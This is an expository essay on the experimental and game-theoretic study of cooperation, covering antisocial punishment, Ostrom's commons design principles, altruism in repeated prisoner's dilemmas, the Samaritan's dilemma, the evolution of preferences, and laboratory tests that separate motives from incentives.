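People's willingness to pay to punish others is useful only if the people they punish are free riders. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports a similar experiment with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds, and each token a member spent on punishment took three tokens from the person punished.

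The cities differed only slightly in how severely people punished those who gave less than the punisher, but they differed a great deal in what Herrmann and colleagues call *antisocial punishment*, the punishment of people who gave as much as the punisher or more. Antisocial punishment was rare in Boston and Melbourne. In Muscat and Athens, some players punished generous contributors about as harshly as free riders.

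| Average contribution out of 20 tokens | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment raised contributions in eleven of the cities but had no clear effect in the other five. The more antisocial punishment there was in a city, the less its players contributed when punishment was possible (rank correlation −0.90).

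Revenge explains part of this antisocial punishment. Players who were punished in one round were more likely to punish cooperators in the next, presumably because they guessed that cooperators had punished them. *On Perverse and Second-Order Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2004) reports that letting players punish others for punishing only partly solves the problem, because it also gives them more opportunity to retaliate. In an experiment co-authored by Fehr, antisocial punishment almost disappeared when judges made the punishment decisions.

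These results are strong evidence against the claim that good rules are sufficient regardless of people's character. The groups in Boston and Athens had the same payoffs, information and powers of punishment, but only those in Boston cooperated at a high level. The difference may not be due to character alone, since people who expect retaliation may be reluctant to punish or contribute even if they mean well. Antisocial punishment was also more severe in countries where the rule of law was weak and where survey respondents were more tolerant of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that private sanctions work best alongside effective courts, not as a replacement for them. However, the study tested only a sample of students in each city, and a correlation across countries cannot establish whether effective courts make people more restrained or the other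 way around.

Punishment can also enforce rules that are not worth having. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* gives the example of communities that punish people for violating sexual purity norms.

### Choosing to live under sanctions

If punishment makes a group richer only after several rounds, people might leave before then. Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach tested this in 2006 with seven groups of twelve. In each of 30 rounds, players chose between two communities, each with its own public goods game. Only one community allowed members to pay 1 token to give another member 1 token or take away 3. Researchers have since adapted the design for language models.

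Only 37 per cent of participants chose the community with sanctions in the first round, and its members earned less at first. By the last round, 93 per cent had joined it. They contributed 19.3 of their 20 tokens, compared with 3.2 in the other community, and earned 51.4 tokens compared with 41.9.

The original experiment had only 84 participants. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated it with 1,008 people in seven European cities. In five of them, at least 81 per cent of players ended up under sanctions, where they contributed and earned more. In Oxford only 64 per cent did, and players under sanctions did not earn clearly more there or in Warsaw. In every city the community with sanctions started poorer, and in Valencia it took ten rounds to pull ahead.

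This complicates premise 3 of the argument for structure, that selection removes cooperators who lack protection. Here competition between communities favoured the one that protected cooperators, because people could see which community earned more and move there. But between 16 and 30 per cent of high contributors in each city did the punishing, so the new arrivals benefited from other people's efforts. The result may also depend on the population. Zurich is the only one of the seven cities that Herrmann and colleagues also studied, and it had little antisocial punishment. But Lo Iacono and colleagues mention a similar experiment in Turkey that supported the main result.

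Agreement before the game can matter as much as the power to punish. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, compared the two in a game about a shared resource, such as a fishery, that yields less for everyone if people overuse it. Some groups could talk, some could fine one another for a fee, and some could do both. Groups that could do neither earned about a fifth of the possible gain from the resource. Groups that could fine but not talk used the resource more carefully, but after fines and fees they kept less than a tenth of the possible gain. Groups that talked once and then chose their own system of fines kept about nine tenths and rarely had to fine anyone.

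### Fisheries, pastures and irrigation canals

Ostrom began with real commons. Her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, describes the older view that self-seeking people will not supply public goods unless a government makes them. In her 1990 book *Governing the Commons*, she compared communities that had managed pastures, forests and irrigation canals for generations with others that had failed. The successful ones had different rules but tended to share eight features, which she called *design principles*:

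1. It is clear who may use the resource and where its boundaries lie.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and people who take more also contribute more.
3. Most people who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
4. The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties start small and rise for serious or repeated offences.
6. Users have a quick and cheap way to settle disputes.
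7. The government accepts their right to organise.
8. In large systems, small local bodies work within larger ones.

Several of these communities gave their monitors a selfish reason to do the job. In the Swiss village of Törbel, the official who fined herders for putting too many cows on the pasture kept half of each fine. On Spanish canals where farmers took water in turn, the next farmer in line had a strong reason to watch the one before, and could do so with almost no effort while waiting.

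The fines are harder to explain as simple deterrence, because they were often tiny compared with what a user could gain by breaking the rule, and far smaller than the condition on *qF* requires. Ostrom's explanation is that many users were willing to comply as long as others did. A small fine reminded the offender that someone was watching and reassured everyone else that cheats got caught. A heavy fine for a farmer who took water in a desperate year might have caused only resentment.

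Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 later studies in 2010 and found that they largely supported the principles. But nobody assigned these rules to villages at random. People who already trusted one another may have found it easier to agree on boundaries and choose honest monitors, so their existing trust may explain part of the rules' success.

### Does anyone punish like this outside the laboratory?

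In 2012 the philosopher Francesco Guala argued that economists had concluded too much from the punishment experiments. He accepted that the experiments reveal a real urge to punish, but not that people who act on it alone and at a loss to themselves sustain cooperation in everyday life. He found little punishment of this kind in anthropologists' accounts of small societies without a state. People gossiped about free riders, mocked them or moved away. When they used violence, they usually agreed on it first so that no one had to face the offender's family alone. In the laboratory, by contrast, punishers remain anonymous.

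Fehr and Gächter's examples from outside the laboratory include punishment by individuals and by whole communities. During the fuel shortage of 1979, American motorists fought people who pushed into queues at petrol stations, and somebody shot one of them dead. The attackers acted individually, took a risk and were very unlikely to benefit. When British miners went on strike in 1984, their communities boycotted shops and expelled strike-breakers from football teams and choirs. Many people took part, and most gave up very little.

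One reply to Guala is that effective threats are seldom carried out. Most of the punishment in Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups took place in the early rounds, and by the tenth round contributions were high and penalties were few. But this makes the objection hard to test, since punishment would be rare whether the threat works or there is no threat. Another reply is that gossip and exclusion can also hurt the people who use them, who may lose a friend or start a quarrel between families. If so, the second-order problem is smaller than in the experiments but still exists.

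Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd published more direct evidence in 2011. They studied the Turkana, herders in East Africa who have no central authority but send hundreds of men on cattle raids against other groups. A warrior who deserts or hangs back in battle may later receive a beating or a fine in livestock. The community discusses the case first, and then men of his own age group carry out the punishment together. Free riders therefore face serious penalties, but as Guala would expect, no one has to impose them alone.

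## What altruism and trustworthiness change in the game

The anger that drives people to punish free riders hardly looks like virtue. Kindness does, and it is easy to put into the payoff table. Suppose that a round is worth

(her own dollars) + α × (Bill's dollars)

to Rose, where α is her *degree of altruism*. At 0 she is selfish, and at 1 she values Bill's dollars as much as her own. Bill has the same α, and each knows how much the other cares.

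| Value to Rose | Bill cooperates | Bill defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Rose cooperates** | 3 + 3α | 5α |
| **Rose defects** | 5 | 1 + α |

If Bill cooperates, Rose wants to cooperate when 3 + 3α is at least 5, so α must be at least 2/3. If he defects, she wants to cooperate when 5α is at least 1 + α, so α must be at least 1/4. Alger and Weibull (2017) show in *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists* that, for any prisoner's dilemma, the threshold is (T − R)/(R − S) if the other player cooperates and (P − S)/(T − P) if the other player defects.

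When α is below 1/4, defecting is still dominant, and two mildly kind people face the same dilemma as two selfish ones. When α is 2/3 or higher, cooperating is dominant and the dilemma disappears. Between these values, each person wants to do the opposite of what the other does. Rose would cooperate with a defector and defect on a cooperator, because her cooperation costs her less and helps him more when he defects. Cooperating with a defector costs her $1 and brings him $4, while cooperating with a cooperator costs her $2 and brings him $3.

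In a single round, this moderate kindness still does some good. If α is 0.4 and neither player can predict the other's move, each cooperates with probability 3/7 in equilibrium. Each earns $2.10 on average, compared with $1 if both were selfish.

### When kindness weakens a threat

Repetition makes matters more complicated. As long as α is below 1/4, altruism and grim trigger support each other. The threshold for cooperation is

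δ ≥ (2 − 3α)/(4 − α),

which falls from 1/2 for selfish players to 1/3 as α approaches 1/4, because kind players have less to gain from cheating.

When α is above 1/4, the threat of punishment is no longer credible. At α = 0.4, a round of mutual defection is worth 1.4 to Rose. If she cooperated while Bill defected, his $5 would be worth 2 to her, so she would rather give in than go on punishing him, and Bill knows this. Bernheim and Stark (1988), in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, pointed out that altruists may be so reluctant to punish a betrayal that they cannot enforce their agreements. Povey (2020), in *Socially Optimal Altruism in a Game of Sequential Punishment*, quotes their remark that others may see an altruist "as a 'softy'". Using Rose and Bill's game with every amount doubled, Alger and Weibull find that grim trigger cannot sustain cooperation for any α between 1/4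 and 2/3, however patient the players are.

They leave other punishments aside, however, and some of these work. Suppose that whoever cheats must cooperate from then on while the injured party defects. At α = 0.4, steady cooperation is worth 4.2 a round to Rose. If she cheats, she gets 5 once and 2 in every later round, so she prefers to cooperate when

4.2 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + 2δ, or δ ≥ 0.27.

Both players are willing to carry out this punishment. The offender would rather cooperate and get 2 than defect and get 1.4, and the injured party would rather defect and get 5 than cooperate and get 4.2. It is also the harshest punishment possible, since an offender can always secure 2 by cooperating. With the right punishment, the pair needs less patience than two selfish players. If δ is about 0.36 or more, one round of this punishment is enough to deter defection.

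The drawback is that Rose and Bill have to agree on who cheated. Grim trigger doesn't require this, because both defect no matter who cheated. Here each would rather be the injured party than go on cooperating, so each has a motive to accuse the other. If they can't agree, they may fall back on playing each round as they would if it were the only one. When α is between 1/4 and 2/3, each then randomizes between cooperating and defecting, and the threat of this sustains cooperation if δ is at least (1 + α)/(4 − α).

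| What follows a defection | Least δ at α = 0 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 | α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both defect for ever | 0.50 | 0.37 | not credible | not credible |
| Both play each round as if it were the only one | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| The offender cooperates for ever and the other defects | not credible | not credible | 0.27 | 0.10 |

In the middle row, more kindness makes cooperation harder once α passes 1/4, because the players do better after cooperation breaks down. Cooperation is still never harder than it is for selfish players in this game, but in other games it can be. *Can Altruism Hinder Cooperation?* (Nakao 2008) studies a game in which two people choose how much to give each other in every round, and after any cheating return to what they would give in a single round. Suppose that a gift of size *a* costs the giver *a*⁴, so that small gifts cost almost nothing.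 Two selfish people can then sustain the best possible gifts if δ is at least 0.25. If each values the other's payoff a ninth as much as their own, they would give nearly half the ideal amount even without any threat, so the punishment takes away much less and δ has to be at least 0.36. If the cost is *a*² instead, a little kindness produces only small gifts without a threat, and altruism always makes cooperation easier.

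Nakao also mentions research on group loans, in which borrowers with close social ties were more likely to default. This fits the theory, but close-knit groups may differ from others in many ways.

Povey divides the effect of altruism into three parts. Altruism reduces the temptation to harm others, reduces the willingness to punish, and can make a punishment less severe, since a fine spent on the neighbours hurts less if one likes them. Povey imagines islanders who take turns finishing a bottle of beer and either walk to the bin or throw the bottle into somebody else's garden. Selfish islanders may keep the island clean if later drinkers threaten to throw their bottles into the offender's garden, while perfect altruists would keep it clean without threats. But islanders who are very kind, though not perfectly, still throw a bottle when the bin is far enough away, and their neighbours are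 too kind to retaliate.

Altruism can also weaken the anger that made people punish free riders in Zurich. *Is altruism bad for cooperation?* (Hwang and Bowles, 2012) models people who punish low contributors out of resentment, and assumes that more altruistic people resent them less. Take a group of four in which each person contributes between 0 and 1, each unit contributed returns 0.3 to everyone, and the cost to the contributor is half the square of the contribution. If the strength of resentment is 0.6 and nobody is altruistic, everyone contributes 0.50, which is just enough to escape punishment. If people give the average payoff of the others a weight of 0.2, they contribute only 0.33, because that is now enough to escape punishment. Contributions don't return to 0.50 until the weight reaches about 0.67. In support of the assumption about punishment, Hwang and Bowles cite experiments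 in which more altruistic American students punished low contributors less, as did Russian adults who had themselves contributed more.

### The Samaritan's dilemma

Even when no one needs punishing, a kind person may be unable to withhold help. The economist James Buchanan analysed this problem in his 1975 essay *The Samaritan's Dilemma*, reprinted in 2025. Suppose Bill first decides whether to work. He earns $6 if he does and nothing if he doesn't. Rose can then spend $3 on help that is worth $8 to Bill if he is destitute but only $3 if he has a job. If α is 0.5, she will help him only if he is destitute, since his $8 gain is worth $4 to her. Bill foresees this, so he doesn't work and ends with $8 instead of $6. Rose spends $3, and the outcome is worth 1 to her instead of the 3 it would have been worth if Bill had worked. If Rose were selfish, she wouldn't help him even if he were destitute,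 so he would work.

Buchanan used the term "passive Samaritan" for a helper like Rose, who would rather not help someone who works. An active Samaritan wants to help whether or not the recipient works, but would still prefer the recipient to work. In both versions, refusing would be the better policy, but helping is the better choice once the need exists. Bernheim and Stark describe a related problem, in which an altruist may do something undesirable early on to discourage others from exploiting her later.

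How well an altruist does can depend on whether she moves first or last. According to Gary Becker's "rotten kid theorem", a generous parent who decides on gifts last can lead even a selfish child to do what is best for the family. In the Samaritan's dilemma, the altruist does better by deciding first. Dijkstra (2002), in *Samaritan vs Rotten Kid*, reconciles the two results. Moving last works only if the selfish person cannot change how much it costs the altruist to benefit him. Bill can change this cost, because if he doesn't work, Rose's $3 gives him $8 of benefit instead of $3. Moving first works when the selfish person's choice directly affects only his own payoff. Bill's choice meets this condition, so he would work if Rose could commit in advance to refusing him help.

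Buchanan hoped that people would find the courage to refuse. An essay on ProMarket calls this "strategic courage" and links it to his concern with individual responsibility. *Post-contractual Anarchy and the Samaritan's Dilemma* (Dughera and Marciano, 2025) explains that he also recommended institutions that take the decision away from the helper. An agency bound by fixed rules can refuse where Rose could not, but it will also refuse some people whose choices did not cause their need.

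### Being known to be trustworthy

Rose's altruism is a liability in these cases because Bill can see and exploit it. A different kind of good character could be an advantage when others can see it. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier imagines *constrained maximisers*, who cooperate with people they expect to cooperate in return and defect against everyone else. *Straightforward maximisers* defect whenever it pays, as it always does in a single prisoner's dilemma. Gauthier argues that a rational person would choose to be a constrained maximiser, because others would then trust them.

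He uses the payoffs 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Suppose that constrained maximisers make up a share *r* of the population. Two of them who meet recognise each other and cooperate with probability *p*. When one meets a straightforward maximiser, there is a probability *q* that he mistakes her for one of his own kind and she exploits him. In all other cases both defect and get 1/3. The average payoffs are

constrained: 1/3 + *rp*/3 − (1 − *r*)*q*/3

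straightforward: 1/3 + 2*rq*/3.

Being constrained pays when *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* is greater than 2*rq*, which simplifies to

*p*/*q* > (*r* + 1)/*r*.

If half the population are constrained maximisers, mutual recognition has to be more than three times as likely as exploitation. If only a tenth are, it has to be more than eleven times as likely, and even if almost everyone is, it has to be more than twice as likely. With Rose and Bill's payoffs, the condition is *p*/*q* > (1 + 3*r*)/(2*r*), so the ratio has to exceed 2.5 when *r* is a half and 6.5 when it is a tenth. A few trustworthy people among many cheats therefore need to be very good judges of character, because they seldom have anyone to cooperate with.

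Gauthier wanted to answer Hobbes's Foole without a sovereign. *Morals by Convention*, a thesis on his theory, finds Hobbes's solution more plausible if people are rational in the usual sense, because Hobbes adds an enforcer. Once Bill has committed himself to cooperating, Rose gains $2 by defecting. If she can reconsider at that moment, her earlier choice to be constrained doesn't stop her. If she can't, Gauthier has to explain how she acquired such a disposition. *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen, 1994) adds that the calculation takes *r* as given, so it may apply only to one rational person joining a population that follows fixed rules. If everyone else is choosing a disposition too, Rose has to predict their choices before she knows *r*.

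The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that people can acquire the disposition through their emotions, which can serve as commitments. Somebody who would feel wretched after cheating a friend doesn't need to resolve not to cheat, and somebody with a fierce temper doesn't need to calculate whether revenge is worthwhile. People with these feelings lose money when nobody is watching. They can still profit overall if the feelings show in a blush or a tone of voice, because others will then offer an honest person deals that they would refuse to a calculating one.

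Frank expected some people to remain dishonest. Suppose people can check potential partners for $0.60 and never misjudge them. Two honest partners earn $3 each, so an honest person who checks and deals only with other honest people nets $2.40. One who doesn't check earns $3 from an honest partner and nothing from a cheat, which averages more than $2.40 only if more than 80 per cent of people are honest. Cheats prosper above that level because people stop checking, but below it people check and cheats can deal only with one another, for $1 each. The population therefore settles at about 80 per cent honest.

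One objection is that people can gain more by faking honesty than by being honest. A cheat who can fake the signs gets $5 from an honest partner instead of $3, so faking is profitable if it costs less than $2. People cannot read one another's intentions as two computer programs can read each other's code, and actors and confidence tricksters show that some people fake emotion very well. Frank replied that the signs are partly involuntary, and that for most people the easiest way to seem honest for years is to be honest. He may be right about friends and colleagues, but a stranger only has to seem honest briefly. *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) models how the ability to deceive evolves alongside what people want. Roughly, efficient cooperation is stable in this model only if deceiving others lowers a defector's payoff by more than defecting raises it.

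### How preferences evolve

The people in Gauthier's theory choose their dispositions, but most people acquire theirs from parents, teachers and genes. In 1992, Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari developed a way to study this, called the *indirect evolutionary approach*. Preferences determine how people act, and material payoffs determine which preferences spread. Someone who dislikes cheating acts on that dislike, but the dislike becomes more common only if people who have it end up with more money.

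Unconditional altruists do badly in this game even if everyone can recognize them, because selfish people exploit them. Rose's original scruple, which was only against cheating people who cooperate, does better. Suppose a share *r* of the population has this scruple and everyone can see who does. Two scrupulous people cooperate and get $3 each, while people in any other pair defect and get $1 each. Scrupulous people average 1 + 2*r* dollars and selfish people average 1 dollar, so the scruple spreads from any starting share, provided scrupulous people expect cooperation from one another.

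If nobody can see anyone else's preferences, a scrupulous person has to guess whether a stranger will cooperate. Cooperating is worthwhile for them only if more than half the population is scrupulous and cooperates. When that holds, the scrupulous average 3*r* and the selfish 1 + 4*r*, so the selfish multiply until the scrupulous stop cooperating and everyone earns $1. Some scrupulous people may remain, because they now earn as much as the selfish, but they no longer cooperate.

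Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya proved much more general results in 2007. When people can see one another's preferences, only efficient outcomes can be stable. When people cannot see them and meet at random, a stable population behaves as if everyone cared only about their own material payoffs, even if some care about other things.

*Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, points out that the models behind the favourable result for visible preferences usually require people to play an equilibrium given their own preferences. If people can use other strategies, the advantage of caring about others can disappear. A selfish person who could commit to cooperating with cooperators would do as well as a scrupulous one.

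Good character can also survive unseen if people tend to meet others like themselves. In *Homo Moralis* (2013), Alger and Weibull measure this tendency with an *index of assortativity*, σ. When a new type is still very rare, σ is the chance that one of its members meets another member. If people meet entirely at random, σ is 0, and if they meet only their own type, it is 1. The preferences that prove stable are partly selfish and partly Kantian. A person who has them maximises

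(1 − κ) × (own payoff, given what the other does) + κ × (own payoff if the other did the same),

where κ is the *degree of morality*. The second part contains the familiar question "What if everyone did that?", which Binmore rejected as an argument for cooperating. Alger and Weibull treat it instead as something Rose cares about, and ask whether caring about it can survive.

They find that evolution favours a degree of morality equal to σ. A rare newcomer meets natives with probability 1 − σ and its own kind with probability σ, so its average payoff is the expression above with σ in place of κ. If the natives already behave in the way that maximises this expression, no newcomer can do better by behaving differently.

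With Rose and Bill's payoffs, people with these preferences always defect if σ is 1/4 or less and always cooperate if it is 2/3 or more. In between, they cooperate with probability

(4σ − 1)/(1 + σ).

Full cooperation requires more than σ = 1/2. At that value, constant defectors meet each other so often that they gain nothing, but players who cheat only occasionally are harder to keep out. When two of them meet, they rarely cheat in the same round, so they seldom receive the $1 payoff that makes constant defection unprofitable.

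In the 2012 working-paper version of the article, Alger and Weibull calculate σ for several ways of meeting. For siblings who take their values from their parents, σ is 1/2, so they would cooperate two thirds of the time. For half-siblings it is 1/4, and they would always defect. If each full sibling instead has a one-in-five chance of picking up the values of a random adult, σ drops to 0.32 and cooperation to about 21 per cent. Outside the family, if people learn their business values at school and 40 per cent go into partnership with a schoolmate, σ is 0.4. The theory therefore predicts that the same person will be more moral with relatives than in an anonymous market.

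These calculations take the pattern of meetings as given. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) lets people choose their partners. When preferences are hidden, the preferences that keep their advantage combine a concern for efficiency with parochialism, a kind of selfishness on behalf of one's group. Parochialism helps because it gives people a stronger incentive to seek out their own kind.

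These models support premise 3 of the argument for structure, that cooperators without protection do not last. Virtue survives selection when others can see it or when virtuous people tend to meet one another, and both conditions are features of the situation rather than of anybody's motives. But unlike a court or a threat of retaliation, they reward people for what they are like. Once Bill has decided to trust Rose, she would still make $2 more by cheating him, and only her character stops her.

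## Experiments that separate motives from incentives

Experimenters can't easily tell from players' moves alone how often character stops people from cheating, since a selfish player and a fair-minded one can play identically for years. To get around this, they change the chance that the game will continue, measure people's generosity in a different game, ask what people would do in a round they knew to be the last, or replace the other player with a computer.

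### Experience and the chance of another round

Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan ran the first experiments on repeated games with an uncertain end, in 1978 and 1983. A greater chance of another round raised cooperation only modestly, and not in every case. But their subjects played just one repeated game under each set of conditions. In later experiments, subjects played many such games, changing partners after each one.

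Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 of the later papers, with 32 combinations of payoffs and continuation probability, 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices. They used these data to estimate how many people would cooperate in the first round of Roth and Murnighan's game.

| Estimated first-round cooperation | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a person's first repeated game | 49% | 55% | 62% |
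| In the seventh | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| In the fifteenth | 20% | 50% | 81% |

Beginners respond much less to the chance of another round than experienced players do. With Rose and Bill's payoffs, the same estimates imply that 43 per cent of beginners cooperate when there will be no second round and 58 per cent when δ is 0.9. By the fifteenth game, the figures are 10 and 75 per cent. The volunteers' characters should not vary with the continuation probability, so this gap is good evidence that the structure of the game affects cooperation.

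Experienced players rarely cooperate when cooperation is not an equilibrium, but making it an equilibrium doesn't guarantee that many will. By the fifteenth game, 17 per cent of people cooperated in the first round where steady cooperation was not an equilibrium, and 53 per cent where it was. Cooperation varied widely among the games where it was an equilibrium. In one, 86 per cent cooperated by the seventh attempt. In another, almost nobody did. That game was equivalent to Rose and Bill's with δ at 0.75, except that a player who cooperated alone lost $15 instead of getting nothing.

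These two games differ in how sure a player has to be that the other will cooperate. In the game where most people cooperated, grim trigger was a better choice than always defecting if a player thought the other was at least 5 per cent likely to cooperate. In the game where almost nobody cooperated, that threshold was 80 per cent. Among experienced players, lowering the threshold by ten percentage points raised cooperation by about eleven points when the threshold was already below 50 per cent, but had no reliable effect when it was higher.

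People also seem to learn how far they can trust the population. They were 12 percentage points more likely to open with cooperation if their previous partner had done so, even though they were now almost certainly facing someone else. A previous game that lasted fifteen rounds instead of five added another 6 percentage points.

Some differences between people persist. Those who cooperated in the first round of their first game were 29 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the first round of later games, after controlling for the payoffs and their experience since. But in games where cooperation is an equilibrium, Dal Bó and Fréchette found that it had no robust link to altruism, patience, gender, economics training or attitudes to risk. They suspect that the first choice may reflect how people react to uncertainty about a partner.

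Few people cooperated unconditionally. Always defecting, grim trigger and tit-for-tat together made up the majority in 15 of the 17 sets of conditions for which researchers had identified people's strategies. Always cooperating accounted for more than 8 per cent in only one of the 17. Win-stay, lose-shift, which did very well in simulations, was never common. Rossetti and Hilbe likewise conclude that theory is better at predicting when people will cooperate than which strategies they will use.

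### Generosity measured in another game

If cooperation came mainly from kindness, people who are kind in other situations should cooperate more. Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand (2014), in *Who Cooperates in Repeated Games*, tested this with 278 people, mostly undergraduates from the Boston area. Each played about eleven repeated games with different partners, and every round had a 7/8 chance of being followed by another. Cooperating cost 2 units and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the session. The computer reversed one move in eight at random. Players knew when it had reversed their own move but not their partner's.

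At the lowest ratio, the only equilibrium was for everyone to always defect. The other three ratios also had equilibria that began with cooperation.

After these games most of the subjects played a *dictator game*, in which they divided $6 between themselves and a stranger who had no say. The stranger would be recruited later, so nobody could use the gift to reward or punish a partner. In all, 45 per cent gave something, and the average gift was $1.07.

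Generosity predicted cooperation only where cooperation was not an equilibrium. According to the researchers' statistical model, people who gave nothing to the stranger cooperated in about 24 per cent of rounds at the lowest ratio, and people who gave something cooperated in about 40 per cent. At the higher ratios the figures were 55 and 59 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

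The finding for the lowest ratio rests on only 72 people, and it weakens when generosity is measured by the size of the gift instead of whether someone gave at all. The gap between the two sets of conditions was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for characteristics such as age and gender. The results at the higher ratios don't rule out some effect of generosity, since they are compatible with givers cooperating up to about 14 points more often, but they make it unlikely that kindness explains most of the difference between people who cooperate and people who don't.

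Dreber and colleagues also calculated what each of eleven strategies would earn against the mix that people used. At a ratio of 4, always defecting would earn 21 units a game, while retaliating only after two defections in a row would earn almost 30. Yet 23 per cent of people always defected. They were not especially selfish. At the higher ratios, people who gave nothing to the stranger were, if anything, less likely to always defect. The researchers think such players may have wrongly expected everyone else to defect, and had trouble discovering their mistake because random errors obscured other people's intentions.

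At a ratio of 1.5, people may have made the opposite mistake. Always defecting earned the most, but 71 per cent of people did something else. This behaviour would make sense if players valued a partner's payoff at 0.22 times their own, but the same weight predicts far more forgiveness at a ratio of 4 than the researchers observed. They also tried Fehr and Schmidt's model, in which people dislike unequal payoffs. At the higher ratios, it favoured suspicious tit-for-tat, which opens with defection, but no more than 5 per cent of people used that strategy.

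When asked why they cooperated, at least three quarters of people rated earning the most points in the long run above helping the other person. But people who said they didn't want to upset their partner cooperated more at every ratio, and people who said cooperating was morally right did so at the higher ratios. Someone may have more than one reason for the same move, and may not know which would be enough on its own.

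### If this were the last round

A dictator game measures how willing people are to give to a stranger who has done nothing for them. Rose had qualms only about cheating people who cooperate with her, so she might keep all $6 and still be an honest partner.

Reuben and Suetens (2011), in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, tested for this kind of reciprocity with 180 people at Tilburg University. One player in each pair moved first. In every round, both players chose one move in case the game continued and another in case the round was the last. The second mover also chose a separate reply to each possible first move. The players learned whether the game had ended only after making these choices.

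If Rose defects in an ordinary last round, she may be selfish, or she may be a reciprocator who expects Bill to defect. This method distinguishes the two by requiring her to say what she would do in the last round if Bill had cooperated.

Most of the cooperation was strategic, in that people returned it only if the game continued. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that few second movers returned cooperation in the last round. Control groups that played without the conditional choices behaved similarly, so asking for those choices probably did not create the pattern.

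The result weakens the case for character less than it seems to. Reuben and Suetens deliberately set the probability of another round too low for cooperation to be an equilibrium among people known to be selfish. The strategic players therefore had a reason to cooperate only because some partners might be reciprocators, as in Kreps and colleagues' model.

Luís Cabral, Erkut Ozbay and Andrew Schotter (2014) also told people when a round was the last, but in games where cooperation was an equilibrium. Either player could veto a proposal, including one that would benefit the other. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that people's choices moved closer to those of a single-round game when they knew there would be no more rounds. The prospect of future favours therefore mattered, even though the players had the same past favours to repay.

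### Cooperating with a computer

In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) replaced the other person with a program. They had 100 students play 24 repeated games against it, and told them that it used grim trigger. The payoffs made cooperation worthwhile when δ was above 0.5, the same threshold as for Rose and Bill. Students had to pass a quiz on the rules, and before each move they saw what the program would do in that round. They had no reason to be kind to the program and didn't have to guess its strategy.

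First-round cooperation rose from 9.5 per cent when δ was 0.1 to 76 per cent when it was 0.7. The rise was steeper than in games between people, presumably because players didn't have to wonder whether their partner would cooperate. People can therefore produce the main pattern in the pooled data without caring about the other player.

However, only two of the 100 students made the best choice every time. Cooperating was worthwhile in a third of the games, but students opened with cooperation in 48 per cent of them. At least 28 per cent of their openings in the other games must have been cooperative, and kindness can hardly explain that. More than half also cooperated at least once after defecting, even though the program was then certain to defect for the rest of the game. Students who did better on a test of careful reasoning made this mistake less often and earned more, but they were also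 more likely to defect late in a game, apparently because they were trying to guess the last round.

Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos (2019) grouped people by their scores on an intelligence test and had them play repeated games. When another round was likely, both groups started out much the same, but the higher-scoring group learned to cooperate. When another round was less likely, no such gap appeared. Grouping people by conscientiousness or agreeableness had only short-lived effects. Duffy and colleagues point out that people with higher scores also made fewer mistakes and earned more. Good rules do not ensure cooperation among people who cannot work out what the rules reward, so some behavior that looks like bad character may come from errors in reasoning.

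*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compares how often people and reinforcement-learning algorithms cooperate in the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. The algorithms learn by trial and error which moves bring them the highest payoffs.

### Cooperation with no future

In the pooled data, between 5 and 42 per cent of people still cooperated in their seventh single-round game, depending on the payoffs. They usually had a different partner in each game.

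Some people who cooperated in the single-round games may have been confused. The closest comparison in the robot experiment is the game with δ = 0.1, where 9.5 per cent cooperated with a program. If confusion is about as common in games between people, it could explain the lowest single-round cooperation rate but not the highest. This is only a rough guide because the payoffs differed, but some people seem to cooperate at a cost to themselves.

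Selfish players who reason backward from a known last round should defect from the start, so early cooperation in such games might look like further evidence of good character. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) reanalysed five earlier experiments and added a new one with two sets of payoffs and two game lengths. Subjects played the same repeated game 20 or 30 times with changing partners. The "hard" payoffs had a larger gain from cheating and a larger loss from cooperating alone.

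| Game | Confidence needed to prefer grim trigger to always defecting | First-round cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Easy payoffs, eight rounds | 19% | rose to nearly 90% |
| Easy payoffs, four rounds | about 40% | mostly 40–60% |
| Hard payoffs, eight rounds | about 40% | mostly 40–60% |
| Hard payoffs, four rounds | 85% | fell with experience |

The two middle rows are the most informative. The eight-round game produced no more cooperation than the four-round game, though it should have if people cooperated in long games because they could not reason back through many rounds. Cooperation depended instead on how confident a player had to be that the other would cooperate. In Rose and Bill's ten-round game, the required confidence is 1/17, the same as when the game has no fixed end and δ is 0.9.

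With experience, people settled on plans to cooperate until a certain round and then defect, or to defect sooner if the other player did. They gradually planned to defect earlier. In the easy eight-round game, this change was so slow that first-round cooperation was still high in the thirtieth game, while last-round cooperation was disappearing. Cooperating for six rounds and then defecting contradicts backward induction, but it is little evidence of good character. Embrey and colleagues simulated much longer experience and found that cooperation kept declining, but might remain substantial for a long time where the payoffs favoured it.

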